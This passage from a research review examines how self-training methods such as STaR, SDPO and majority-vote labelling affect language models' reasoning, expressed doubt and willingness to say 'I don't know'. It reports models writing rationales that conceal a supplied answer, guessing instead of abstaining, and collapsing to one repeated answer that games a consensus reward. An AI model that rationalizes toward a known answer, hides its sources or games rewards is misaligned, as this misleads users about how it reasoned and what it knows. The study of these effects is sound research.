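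|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500. Training on its own unhinted rationales barely changed that score, so nearly all of the 16.2-point loss comes from the hinted ones. AIME has only 60 problems, so the exact size of the loss there is uncertain, but it was at least 26.7 points in every run.

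The hinted rationales were also shorter, which could have caused the damage. To check, Lee and colleagues cut each longer unhinted rationale to the length of its hinted counterpart while keeping the correct answer. A model trained on these shortened rationales scored 95.0 percent on MATH-500, so length was not the cause.

A better explanation is that the hinted rationales often stated the answer before deriving it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47 percent of hinted rationales and 27 percent of unhinted ones. Lee and colleagues trained one model on the 438 hinted rationales that gave the answer early and another on the remaining 497. The model trained on early answers scored 64.2 percent on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2 percent. Models trained on unhinted rationales for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent, so the choice of problems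 does not explain the difference.

They then edited each of the 438 rationales to delete the line that first stated the answer. This removed about 1.4 percent of a typical rationale but raised the score from 64.2 to 88.8 percent. Stating the answer early therefore accounts for most of the damage.

The model trained with hints still gave its final answer early when it no longer had them. It did so in 49 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, compared with 37 percent for the model trained without hints. It answered early in 74 percent of its incorrect solutions and 45 percent of its correct ones. This looks like premature commitment to an answer, although the experiment did not measure the model's confidence.

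The model trained on hinted rationales also failed to give a usable answer within the length limit on 7.4 percent of problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other model. In these cases the model kept working until it ran out of space, without saying that it could not solve the problem, so the failures are not honest non-answers.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to reach the supplied answer, rather than from seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 to 4.3 points. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

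The same experiment with programming problems lowered scores by about nine points on two coding benchmarks, even though every program in the training data had passed its tests. There was no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The model trained with hints scored 0.8 points lower on MMLU, which covers a broad range of academic subjects, and 2.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Both differences could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, which requires choosing an option and involves little derivation. But the training data was still mathematics, so the result does not show that hints are harmless when the training questions are multiple-choice.

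The main experiment shows that hints can damage reasoning, but it does not measure their effect on abstention. Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without a hint, so the hinted rationales did not replace honest admissions of ignorance.

### Why hints helped in STaR and did harm here

STaR used hinted rationales for failed questions that would otherwise have had no example. In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, hinted rationales replaced unhinted ones that were already correct, so we should expect hints to look worse there than in STaR.

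Lee and colleagues also ran a version closer to STaR. They kept the correct rationales the model wrote without hints and used hints only for problems it had failed. The results on MATH-500 were as follows:

| Model | Hinted share of training data | Accuracy without hinted examples | Accuracy with hinted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% |

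The two models lost 4.0 and 1.5 points when hinted rationales were added for the failed problems, so leaving those problems out was better. They lost much more, 16.2 and 7.3 points, when all the data was hinted. The evidence is limited, since the first row appears to come from one training run and the second is an average of two.

The amount of hinted data explains part of the difference. If the loss were proportional to the hinted share, the two models would have lost about 7.4 and 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models lost less because they also learned something new from the added problems. In STaR's CommonsenseQA run, hinted questions made up only about a tenth of the training set, so any harm would have been small and the benefit could more easily outweigh it.

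The starting models also differed greatly. GPT-J answered only 36.6 percent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly before STaR, so even mediocre rationales could have improved it. Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, so its accuracy could fall much further. Lee and colleagues tested eight models with fully hinted data. The three that began below 90 percent on MATH-500 lost 1.2 to 8.8 points, while the five that began above 90 percent lost 12.2 to 29.8.

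Initial accuracy explains only part of the loss. The loss was larger for models that were more likely to state the answer early when given a hint, and this relationship remained strong after Lee and colleagues controlled for initial accuracy. The strength of the relationship is hard to estimate precisely from only eight models.

A developer could easily miss the harm rationalization does to a weaker model, because the model's score can still rise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6 percent to 90.7 percent after training on the mixed data, but it reached 92.2 percent when trained without the hinted examples.

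The type of task probably matters too. STaR's clearest gain outside arithmetic was on multiple-choice questions, where rationales were usually only a sentence or two. A rationale that short has little room to announce an answer and then argue towards it at length.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) provides some further evidence that the effect depends on the task. It had four models rewrite their explanations for questions they had answered incorrectly, with the correct label visible, and used the explanations as worked examples in prompts. With randomly chosen examples, average performance fell by 0.035 on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with explanations, and rose by 0.067 on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. No training took place, so this is only indirect evidence about STaR.

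### Hiding the supplied answer

Sometimes a hinted rationale openly refers to the hint. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) used a version of STaR to train a model for the security company CrowdStrike to classify alerts as malicious or benign. When they showed the model the correct label for alerts it had misclassified, its explanations often resembled "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". Such a rationale passes the correctness filter but is useless once the label is no longer in the prompt.

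Khanna and colleagues made two changes. They told the model not to acknowledge that it had seen the answer and to write as if it were classifying the alert itself. They also had a larger model score each rationale from 1 to 5 for how much it read like independent analysis, and kept those that scored at least 3. Self-training as a whole raised test accuracy from 66.1 to 76.0 percent, but they did not test it without hinted rationales, so we don't know how much the hinted rationales contributed.

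Their filter removes obvious references to the hint and rationales that ignore the evidence, but passing it doesn't show that the model could have reached the verdict without the hint. The filter may even select the rationales that best hide where the answer came from.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding the answer makes the reasoning less dependent on it. They gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model real user queries with finished responses and asked it to write reasoning that connected the two. They then measured in three ways how much the reasoning depended on the response.

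- **Lexical anchoring** measures how much of the response's distinctive vocabulary appears in the reasoning, leaving out words that were already in the query.
- **Trajectory anchoring** measures how much seeing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word of the reasoning.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the response. Good reasoning should do this to some extent, but a very high score suggests that the reasoning largely encodes the response.

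For reasoning $R$, query $Q$ and response $A$, trajectory anchoring is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \left[H\!\left(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\right) - H\!\left(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\right)\right],$$

where $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning written so far and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of zero means that, on average, seeing the response made the model no more certain about what to write next.

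Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with prompts that told the model not to reveal the response. They also tested having the model first outline abstract steps, such as planning and inference, and then use the outline to write the full reasoning. The table gives the scores for each approach on a normalized scale, where lower means less dependence.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
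|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger prohibition | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Forbidding the model to reveal the response slightly reduced vocabulary overlap but made its word choice depend more on the response. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. To avoid revealing the response, the model may have to keep track of it throughout. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

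Khanna and colleagues used a prompt with a similar prohibition, which may have had the same effect. But their hints were one-word labels rather than complete responses, and they did not measure how much the reasoning depended on the hints.

Peng and colleagues also used a larger Qwen model to write reasoning for 100,000 queries, and trained other models on it. Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 70.0 to 33.3 percent after training on reasoning from the neutral prompt, and was the same after training on reasoning from the prompt with the stronger prohibition. We should not attribute the whole drop to the visible responses, because the training data lacked comparable mathematics and the test had no model trained on unhinted reasoning for comparison.

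A smaller experiment did include that comparison. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, a model trained on ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, and one trained on reasoning written with the response visible scored 44.0. The drop was small, perhaps because an open-ended request can have many acceptable replies.

Writing an outline first reduced all three kinds of dependence, and training a separate model to produce the outlines and reasoning helped further. With that version, Qwen3-8B scored 44.2 percent on AIME, about 11 points higher than with the neutral prompt but about 26 points below its score before training.

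## Do the kept rationales still express doubt?

A training set with no honest non-answers can still contain a good deal of doubt. A model may write "wait, that can't be right", correct a slip and finish with the right answer. The correctness filter keeps this rationale because it checks only the final answer.

STaR's gradient covers every word of a kept rationale, so training makes a "wait" or "perhaps" on the way to a correct answer more likely, along with the calculations around it. The filter can still reduce doubt across the training set if doubtful rationales reach wrong answers more often than confident ones.

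### What the filter does on its own

Let $D$ mean that a rationale expresses doubt and $C$ that it ends in the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the share of doubtful rationales among those the filter keeps is

$$P(D \mid C) = P(D)\,\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(C)}.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 rationales for a question express doubt. Of these, 24 reach the correct answer, as do 24 of the 40 confident ones. The filter keeps these 48 correct rationales, half of which express doubt, so the share expressing doubt falls from 60 to 50 percent. If rationales that express doubt were correct as often as confident ones, the share would not change.

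Rationales that express doubt are right less often. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drew 100 responses per question and compared the correct and incorrect responses to the same question. In two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, incorrect responses had more hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "might", and more words such as "wait" and "however", after adjusting for length. Comparing responses to the same question matters because hard questions tend to produce more errors and more doubt. A response typically contained 5 to 30 of these words, which suggests that most correct responses still had some.

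*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the labelling of classroom dialogue. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) studied answers instead of rationales and found hedges in 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. At the error rates it reports, a correctness filter would discard 64 percent of the hedged answers and 40 percent of the unhedged ones, lowering the hedged share from about 17 to 11 percent.

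### What a supplied solution does

Much more doubt disappears when the prompt includes a solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and varied how much of a correct solution the prompt contained. They counted ten marker words in each response: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below is the average count divided by the average length.

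| Supplied in the prompt | Correct | Length in tokens | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unguided) | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only, without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

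With the full solution visible, the number of markers fell by 95 percent. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the markers also became about two-thirds less frequent per 1,000 tokens.

The table includes wrong responses, which made up 70 percent of the unguided ones. Wrong responses tend to contain more doubt, so higher accuracy may explain some of the fall in markers. It probably explains only a small part, because supplying only the final write-up raised accuracy from 30 to 78 percent but lowered the marker count by just 12 percent.

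Asking the model to express doubt restored little of it. When Kim and colleagues gave the model the full solution but told it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, the count rose from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5.

### Training on the two kinds of rationale

Kim and colleagues then made two training sets, each with 800 correct responses, and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each. That model had written one set unguided and the other with the full solution in view.

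| Test | Before training | Trained on unguided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 (easier competition problems) | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH-500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

Every response in both sets passed the correctness filter, but only the solution-guided set lost most of its doubt, so in this experiment the loss came from the supplied solution, not the filter. The unguided set is close to what ordinary rejection sampling produces, and training on it barely changed the model's accuracy.

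Kim and colleagues attribute the large drop to the missing doubt, but this comparison can't establish that because the unguided responses were also much longer, averaging about 12,000 tokens compared with about 2,000 for the guided ones. Lee and colleagues found that hinted rationales can also have other faults, such as giving the answer too early.

### Rewarding correct answers without showing them

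The same paper used reinforcement learning to compare training with and without a supplied solution. GRPO rewards correct answers without showing the model a solution, so it is the closest of the paper's methods to repeated filtering, although it also penalizes wrong answers. It slightly increased the number of markers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the result depended on the model's "thinking mode", which makes it reason at length before answering. GRPO increased the markers with the mode off and reduced them with it on, where the model used the most markers to begin with. Rewarding correct answers can therefore increase or decrease expressed doubt, and the effect may depend on how much doubt the model expressed at the start.

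The other method, SDPO, works more like rationalization. The model writes a response without help, while a copy of it is given the correct solution and computes its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The two sets of probabilities differed more than average on all the marker words examined, and most on "Hmm", where the gap was up to 6.8 times the average.

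SDPO sharply reduced the markers of doubt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and lowered its AIME 2024 score by about 40 percent. Qwen3-8B's score fell by about 12 percent with thinking mode on. In both cases, the teacher was a fixed copy of the model. When Kim and colleagues let the copy slowly follow the model being trained, the DeepSeek model's responses became even shorter and its accuracy fell further. They describe this as a feedback loop, in which a more confident model becomes a more confident teacher. Rationalization over several rounds could create a similar loop, because the model trained in one round writes the hinted rationales for the next.

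### Does losing the doubt cause the harm?

To test whether suppressing the marker words lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalized them directly. They ran GRPO on the DeepSeek model as before, but whenever a response contained one of the ten words, they set the training score for that word to −0.5 or lower, even if the final answer was correct. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate. Accuracy fell less than with SDPO, possibly because the model can express doubt in other words.

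The penalty experiment is better evidence of causation than the fine-tuning comparison, because the model saw no solutions. But the penalty also applied when a word such as "check" or "likely" expressed no doubt, and it discouraged words that correct solutions use. Penalizing ten equally common neutral words would help show how much of the damage comes specifically from losing doubt.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told each of five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt". They kept 800 correct responses from each model and fine-tuned that model on them. The table gives AIME 2024 scores, with the number of problems solved out of 30 in parentheses.

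| Model | Before | After training on responses without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% (4) | 6.7% (2) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 3.3% (1) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 10.0% (3) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% (15) | 30.0% (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% (24) | 43.3% (13) |

All five models got worse, although every training response was correct and none came from a prompt that included the answer. The individual figures are not very reliable. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the first model's loss amounts to two problems. Scores also depend heavily on the sampling settings, which moved the untrained 32-billion-parameter model between 50, 70 and 80 percent. The table uses the highest score. Measured from the lowest score, the model's loss would be 6.7 points instead of 36.7.

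In another experiment in the companion paper, Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions by two base models partway through, inserted an expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the models continue. This corrected about 15 percent of the failed solutions, more than continuing from the same point without the phrase. The phrase did not identify any mistake, so even a general expression of doubt can help a model recover from an error.

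### Where confident reasoning did no harm

In chemistry, SDPO's responses became shorter and expressed less doubt, but SDPO still achieved higher accuracy than GRPO. The method's developers reported these results, and Kim and colleagues looked into why mathematics was different. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, with 90 percent used for training and the rest for testing. A model that has practised the same kind of question hundreds of times may have little need to reconsider its approach. The mathematics set had about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems were different from those used in training.

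Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between one and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. But on new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. Confident reasoning therefore seems safe when the test questions closely resemble the training questions. A developer who tests only on such questions could miss the loss on other questions.

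### Can marker words measure doubt?

Counting words is a crude way to measure doubt. One of the solution-guided responses that Kim and colleagues print begins "Hmm, okay, let's break this down step by step" and then solves the problem directly, so its "Hmm" expresses little or no doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) estimated when three models had settled on an answer and found that "wait" and "but" were common at the start of sentences both before and after that point. So some apparent reconsideration comes after the answer has stopped changing.

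Doubt can also appear without any of the listed words. In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues blocked two models from using nine of those words. Accuracy fell by around 10 percent, and the models sometimes switched to phrases such as "hold on" or "it's possible that".

As one of several checks on the word list in their self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 solutions by eight models. The ten markers on the list and their variants accounted for 75 to 93 percent of the occurrences of the most common phrases, depending on the model family. The list leaves out "I think", which made up 13 percent of the phrases extracted from the DeepSeek models.

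They also had GPT-5.4 count all expressions of doubt, not just the ten words. It found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. These counts changed in the same direction as the marker counts, but they are much lower than the 182.5 in the first experiment, so we shouldn't read that figure as 182 separate doubts.

The markers do seem to carry some information about uncertainty. In unguided responses, entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next word, was about 3.5 times the overall average at the markers. The companion paper also reports that DeepSeek models used more markers on harder problems, and that smaller models used more than larger ones.

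The filter can also reduce the doubt expressed in the kept rationales by dropping the hardest questions, whose rationales would probably have contained the most markers of doubt. The comparison by Wang and colleagues does not capture this effect because it only compares responses to the same question.

Expressed doubt is often mistaken, too. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine 320 responses that expressed doubt about a reasoning model's own work without having identified an error. On average across four models, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4 percent of cases. Such doubt can still be a useful prompt to check, but it is poor evidence that the model can't answer correctly.

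### Doubt along the way and "I don't know" at the end

A model can express doubt throughout a rationale and never give an honest non-answer. Kim and colleagues show an unguided response to a problem about placing rooks on a chessboard. The model reaches 40,320, raises the question of why the total is exactly 8!, and writes that "perhaps it's best to just accept that the total number is 40,320". The answer is correct, so the filter would keep the rationale, including the doubt. But the model resolves that doubt by accepting the number without working out why it is right.

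Some evaluations explicitly separate expressions of doubt from the final answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, because the model still commits to a direction. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) distinguishes a signal of uncertainty inside the reasoning from the confidence attached to the final answer.

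The correctness filter keeps a rationale that expresses doubt only if it ends with the answer in the key. In the earlier pencil example, where the key gives 30, the filter keeps a rationale that includes "Wait, the question doesn't give the size of a pack. Perhaps it's ten" and ends with 30. It discards one that makes the same observation but ends with "I can't tell". If the key contains only definite answers, training on the kept rationales may therefore teach the model to notice a problem and answer anyway.

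*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models on questions that called for a non-answer. The models expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final replies, but still gave definite answers. When the judging model counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, it also wrongly classed more replies to answerable questions as abstentions, especially for a model designed to write "Wait" often.

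## Does each round's training set contain fewer honest non-answers?

The number of honest non-answers in the training set usually does not fall from round to round, because it is already zero in the first round. A strict correctness filter removes every honest non-answer if the answer key holds only definite answers. The number the model writes before filtering can still decline.

A single query to one preprint archive returned no studies that count honest non-answers in successive filtered training sets, though a study that uses different wording may exist. The evidence therefore comes from arithmetic and from experiments that measured related quantities.

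### Three counts

A researcher could count non-answers among the raw samples or among the samples the filter keeps. They could separately count the unsolved questions that drop out of the training set.

Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 questions once. It gets 500 right and 300 wrong, and declines 200. The raw samples contain 200 non-answers, but the training set contains only the 500 correct answers, so it has no non-answers and is missing 500 questions. After a round of training, the model gets 600 right and 280 wrong, and declines 120. The raw samples now contain 80 fewer non-answers, while the training set covers 100 more questions and still has no non-answers.

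Published figures tend to describe the rejected samples or the missing questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), which trains a model to decide when to ask the user for clarification, reports the share of samples its filter rejected for scoring too low. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, that share fell from 66 percent in the first round to 57 and then 52 percent. On another set, PACIFIC, it fell from 25 to 14 and then 11 percent. These figures don't separate wrong answers from non-answers, so non-answers could have risen, fallen or stayed level.

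Fewer questions should be missing from the training set as the model improves. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran two rounds of STaR-style training and measured how many problems the model could solve with a verifier's help. That number rose in both rounds, although the gains slowed on the easier of the two problem sets.

Self-training may still leave the hardest questions unsolved. *Phantom Gains* (2026) looked at problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved. Rejection-sampling self-training significantly improved the solve rate on at most two of them in any run, while training on an external teacher's solutions did so on eight to eleven. "I don't know" would therefore remain an honest reply to most of these problems after self-training.

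### Restarting from the original model or continuing from the last one

Non-answers can become steadily rarer among the raw samples only if the effect of one round carries over to the next. This happens when each round continues training the latest model, but it does not happen automatically in STaR, which trains the original model afresh each round.

Suppose the original model gives honest non-answers in 40 percent of its replies to unsolved questions, and each training run removes a quarter of them. The table shows the percentage left after each round.

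| Method | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last model | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| Restart from the original | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Restart, with 20% more training each round | 40% | 30% | 28.3% | 26.4% |

The kept data contains no non-answers in any row. The assumption that training removes a quarter is invented. The true figure could be zero, because any loss on unsolved questions has to come from generalization.

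The last row is closer to what STaR did. Zelikman and colleagues generally began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20 percent each round. If every 40 steps removed a quarter of the remaining non-answers, the rate would fall to about 9 percent by the tenth round, even though every round started from the same model. On GSM8K they kept increasing the number until the thirtieth round, when it reached 7,912, nearly 200 times the first round's. The effect of extra steps would probably level off, but restarting doesn't keep the amount of training constant.

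Restarting also doesn't stop the training data from changing. Each round's examples come from the previous round's model, so if that model writes more confident rationales, the next one learns from them. Zelikman and colleagues observed that rationales drifted away from the style of the original worked examples, and that keeping those examples in the sampling prompt greatly reduced this drift. They did not track whether the rationales became more confident. A prompt whose examples all end in definite answers may discourage non-answers, so reducing the drift may not lead to more of them.

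The clearest evidence that non-answers decline as a run continues comes from reinforcement learning. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct reply and −1 for anything else. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. When they scored abstentions at 0 instead of −1, the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate, so continued training alone was not enough to cause the decline.

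A correctness filter may work more slowly, because it leaves non-answers out instead of penalizing them as GRPO can.

### When the kept data can lose non-answers gradually

The training set can lose non-answers over several rounds only if it contains some to begin with. A lenient grader can let some in. Suppose a model acting as judge wrongly passes 5 percent of non-answers. If 40 of every 100 samples are non-answers in the first round, two of them reach the training set. If the number sampled then falls to 30 and 22.5 in the next two rounds, the number kept falls to 1.5 and about 1.1. Training on these few might also slow the decline.

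A score filter with a rising threshold, like the one in ReST, can instead produce a sudden drop in honest non-answers. If a reward model gave "I don't know" a middling score, non-answers would pass at first and disappear once the threshold rose above that score.

Some filters accept non-answers by design. As one of their baselines, Wei and colleagues adapted rejection-sampling fine-tuning by drawing 256 responses to each question. If any were correct, they kept a rationale that led to the correct answer. If none were, they kept one that ended in "I don't know". (Relabelling failures in this way is also a method for preserving abstention, which a later section covers.)

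They probed the model's knowledge only once. If a developer repeated the procedure every round, the number of kept non-answers could fall because the model had learned to solve more questions, which would be an improvement. But it could also fall because the model had stopped writing "I don't know" rationales, which would be a problem because the procedure picks them from the model's own samples.

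Expressions of uncertainty can also survive self-training when they help another agent reach the right answer. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of self-training with a small group of agents, all copies of one model. An "asker" sends a question to two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search medical abstracts. Each helper marks its reply as an answer or a hedge, and the asker chooses between the two replies. The reward depends on the asker's final reply, with a small penalty for searching.

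In one of their examples, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches and answers "Forges de Pompey". The other guesses Australia but marks its reply as a hedge. The asker picks the first reply, which is correct. If the filter selects this exchange, every turn becomes a training example, including the wrong, hedged guess. A filter that graded each reply separately would have discarded that guess.

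The hedges were useful because the asker didn't know which helper had which search tool. When Eisenstein and colleagues told the asker, the helpers' choice between answering and hedging became less predictive of whether they were right. Even in the original version, a hedge includes a guess. A bare "I don't know" as the final reply would share no words with the reference answer, so it would score zero.

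General instruction data can also add honest non-answers to the training set, as the 200,000 extra examples used for DeepSeek-R1 could have. Their share of the set may still fall even if their number does not. Suppose a developer adds the same 200,000 general examples in every round, and 1,000 of them are honest non-answers. If the filtered reasoning data grows from 300,000 to 600,000 examples, their share falls from 0.2 to 0.125 percent. If the latest model rewrites the general data each round, their number could fall too.

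### Labels set by majority vote

Some self-training methods have no answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that STaR could run on questions alone by treating the most common answer among several samples as the reference. For extracted answers $a_1,\ldots,a_k$, the label is

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a).$$

*Better, Faster* (2026) uses this rule when reference answers are unavailable, and reports results only slightly worse than with true answers. The answer key excluded non-answers, but the vote could in principle keep them if "I don't know" were the most common reply.

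Suppose a model answers the question about Maria's three packs of pencils ten times. Four samples are non-answers noting that the pack size is missing, three give 30, two give 36 and one gives 24. If the trainer counts non-answers in the vote, the non-answer wins four to three, and all four non-answers pass the filter. If the trainer drops non-answers before the vote, 30 becomes the target, and three samples with an invented pack size enter the training set. The apparent agreement on 30 also rises from three in ten to three in six.

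Counting non-answers in the vote can also make the training target worse. Suppose the same model gives four non-answers, three replies of 85, two of 75 and one of 95 for the sum 47 + 38. Training on the most common reply would then teach it to decline a sum that it sometimes gets right, whereas dropping the non-answers would give the correct target. Non-answers with different wording also need to be grouped. Otherwise "I don't know" and "the question doesn't say" split the vote, and a guess may win.

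Published methods generally vote on final answers that a program extracts from each sample, as *TTVS* (2026) does. The extraction step then determines what happens to a non-answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 32 samples per question for reinforcement learning on mathematics, voted only among the samples with an extractable solution, and discarded any question for which no sample had one. *PaceReasoner* (2026) also votes on extracted answers, and gives no reward for agreement if there are none.

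Under either rule, a non-answer written in ordinary prose would probably not count, so it could never become the target. A non-answer such as "cannot be determined" might count if it appeared where the final answer belongs and the program accepted text there. The same honest reply to the pencil question could therefore win the vote or be left out of it, depending on its format.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which rewards the most common answer only if it has strong support and a clear lead over the others. Otherwise the method gives no positive label, which might keep the model from learning that Maria has 30 pencils. But the question then provides no positive training signal, so the model still gets no example of an honest non-answer.

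Majority voting can select non-answers if the model still writes them fairly often. Before any training, Wei and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer by majority vote. As they increased the number of samples per question, accuracy and abstention both rose, and wrong answers fell. After training for accuracy alone, abstention stayed near zero however many samples went into the vote, since voting can't recover non-answers that the model has stopped writing.

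More samples don't make the winning answer true, either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The winner among a few samples may differ by chance from the model's most common answer overall, which becomes less likely with more samples. The model's most common answer may also be wrong. Dropping non-answers on the pencil question causes the second kind of error, because 30 would still win with a thousand samples in the same proportions.

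Scoring an answer by the share of samples that agree with it is a softer version of the vote, with a similar weakness. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe methods that train the model to prefer answers with high scores of this kind. They found that the rationales behind widely shared answers were often faulty, even when the answer was right. Agreement is therefore not good evidence that the model knew the answer, and a guess can spread in later rounds because the model already makes it often.

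Shafayat and colleagues saw an extreme form of this feedback. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, their model's accuracy rose at first and began to fall after about 400 to 600 training steps. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Repeating one answer earns a perfect reward because all the samples agree. If the program could extract "I don't know", giving that reply every time would also earn a perfect reward, so majority voting could in theory make abstention either more or less common.

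Training was much more stable, with comparable accuracy, when the labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. This resembles restarting in STaR because a later model's habits cannot affect the labels. But fixed labels also preserve the original vote's mistakes, including any guess that won because non-answers were left out.

They also avoided the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by accuracy or by how often the samples agreed. Choosing by agreement would tend to leave out questions the model is unsure about, so it may stabilize training but give the model even less practice at declining to answer.

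### Fewer non-answers from a better model

A developer may want non-answers to decline. Once a model has learned to add, for example, it no longer needs to say that it doesn't know 47 + 38. But the number of non-answers also falls when a model starts guessing, so the raw count isn't enough to tell which has happened.

A more useful measure is the number of non-answers per question that the current model still fails to answer correctly:

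$$A_t=\frac{\text{non-answers in round }t}{\text{non-answers in round }t+\text{wrong answers in round }t}.$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, the model at first declined 200 of the 500 questions it failed to answer correctly, or 40 percent. After training, it declined 120 of 400 such questions, or 30 percent. At the original rate, it would have declined 160. Better accuracy therefore accounts for 40 of the 80 lost non-answers, and the lower rate of declining accounts for the other 40.

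The table applies the same calculation to Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, before and after training with the reward that treats non-answers as errors. The non-answer rate is 100 percent minus the percentages of correct and wrong replies.

| | Correct | Wrong | Non-answers | Non-answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
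| Without retrieved documents, before | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 26% |
| Without retrieved documents, after | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 0% |
| With retrieved documents, before | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 15% |
| With retrieved documents, after | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Without documents, the gain in accuracy accounts for little of the drop in non-answers. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points while non-answers fell by 15.4, so wrong answers rose by 12.7. With documents, the raw figures look much better because accuracy rose by 11.5 points and wrong answers fell. But if the model had kept declining at its original rate, it would still have given non-answers to about 6 percent of all questions, not 0.2 percent. These test results come from reinforcement learning, so they show how to use the measure but not how fast a correctness filter would reduce it.

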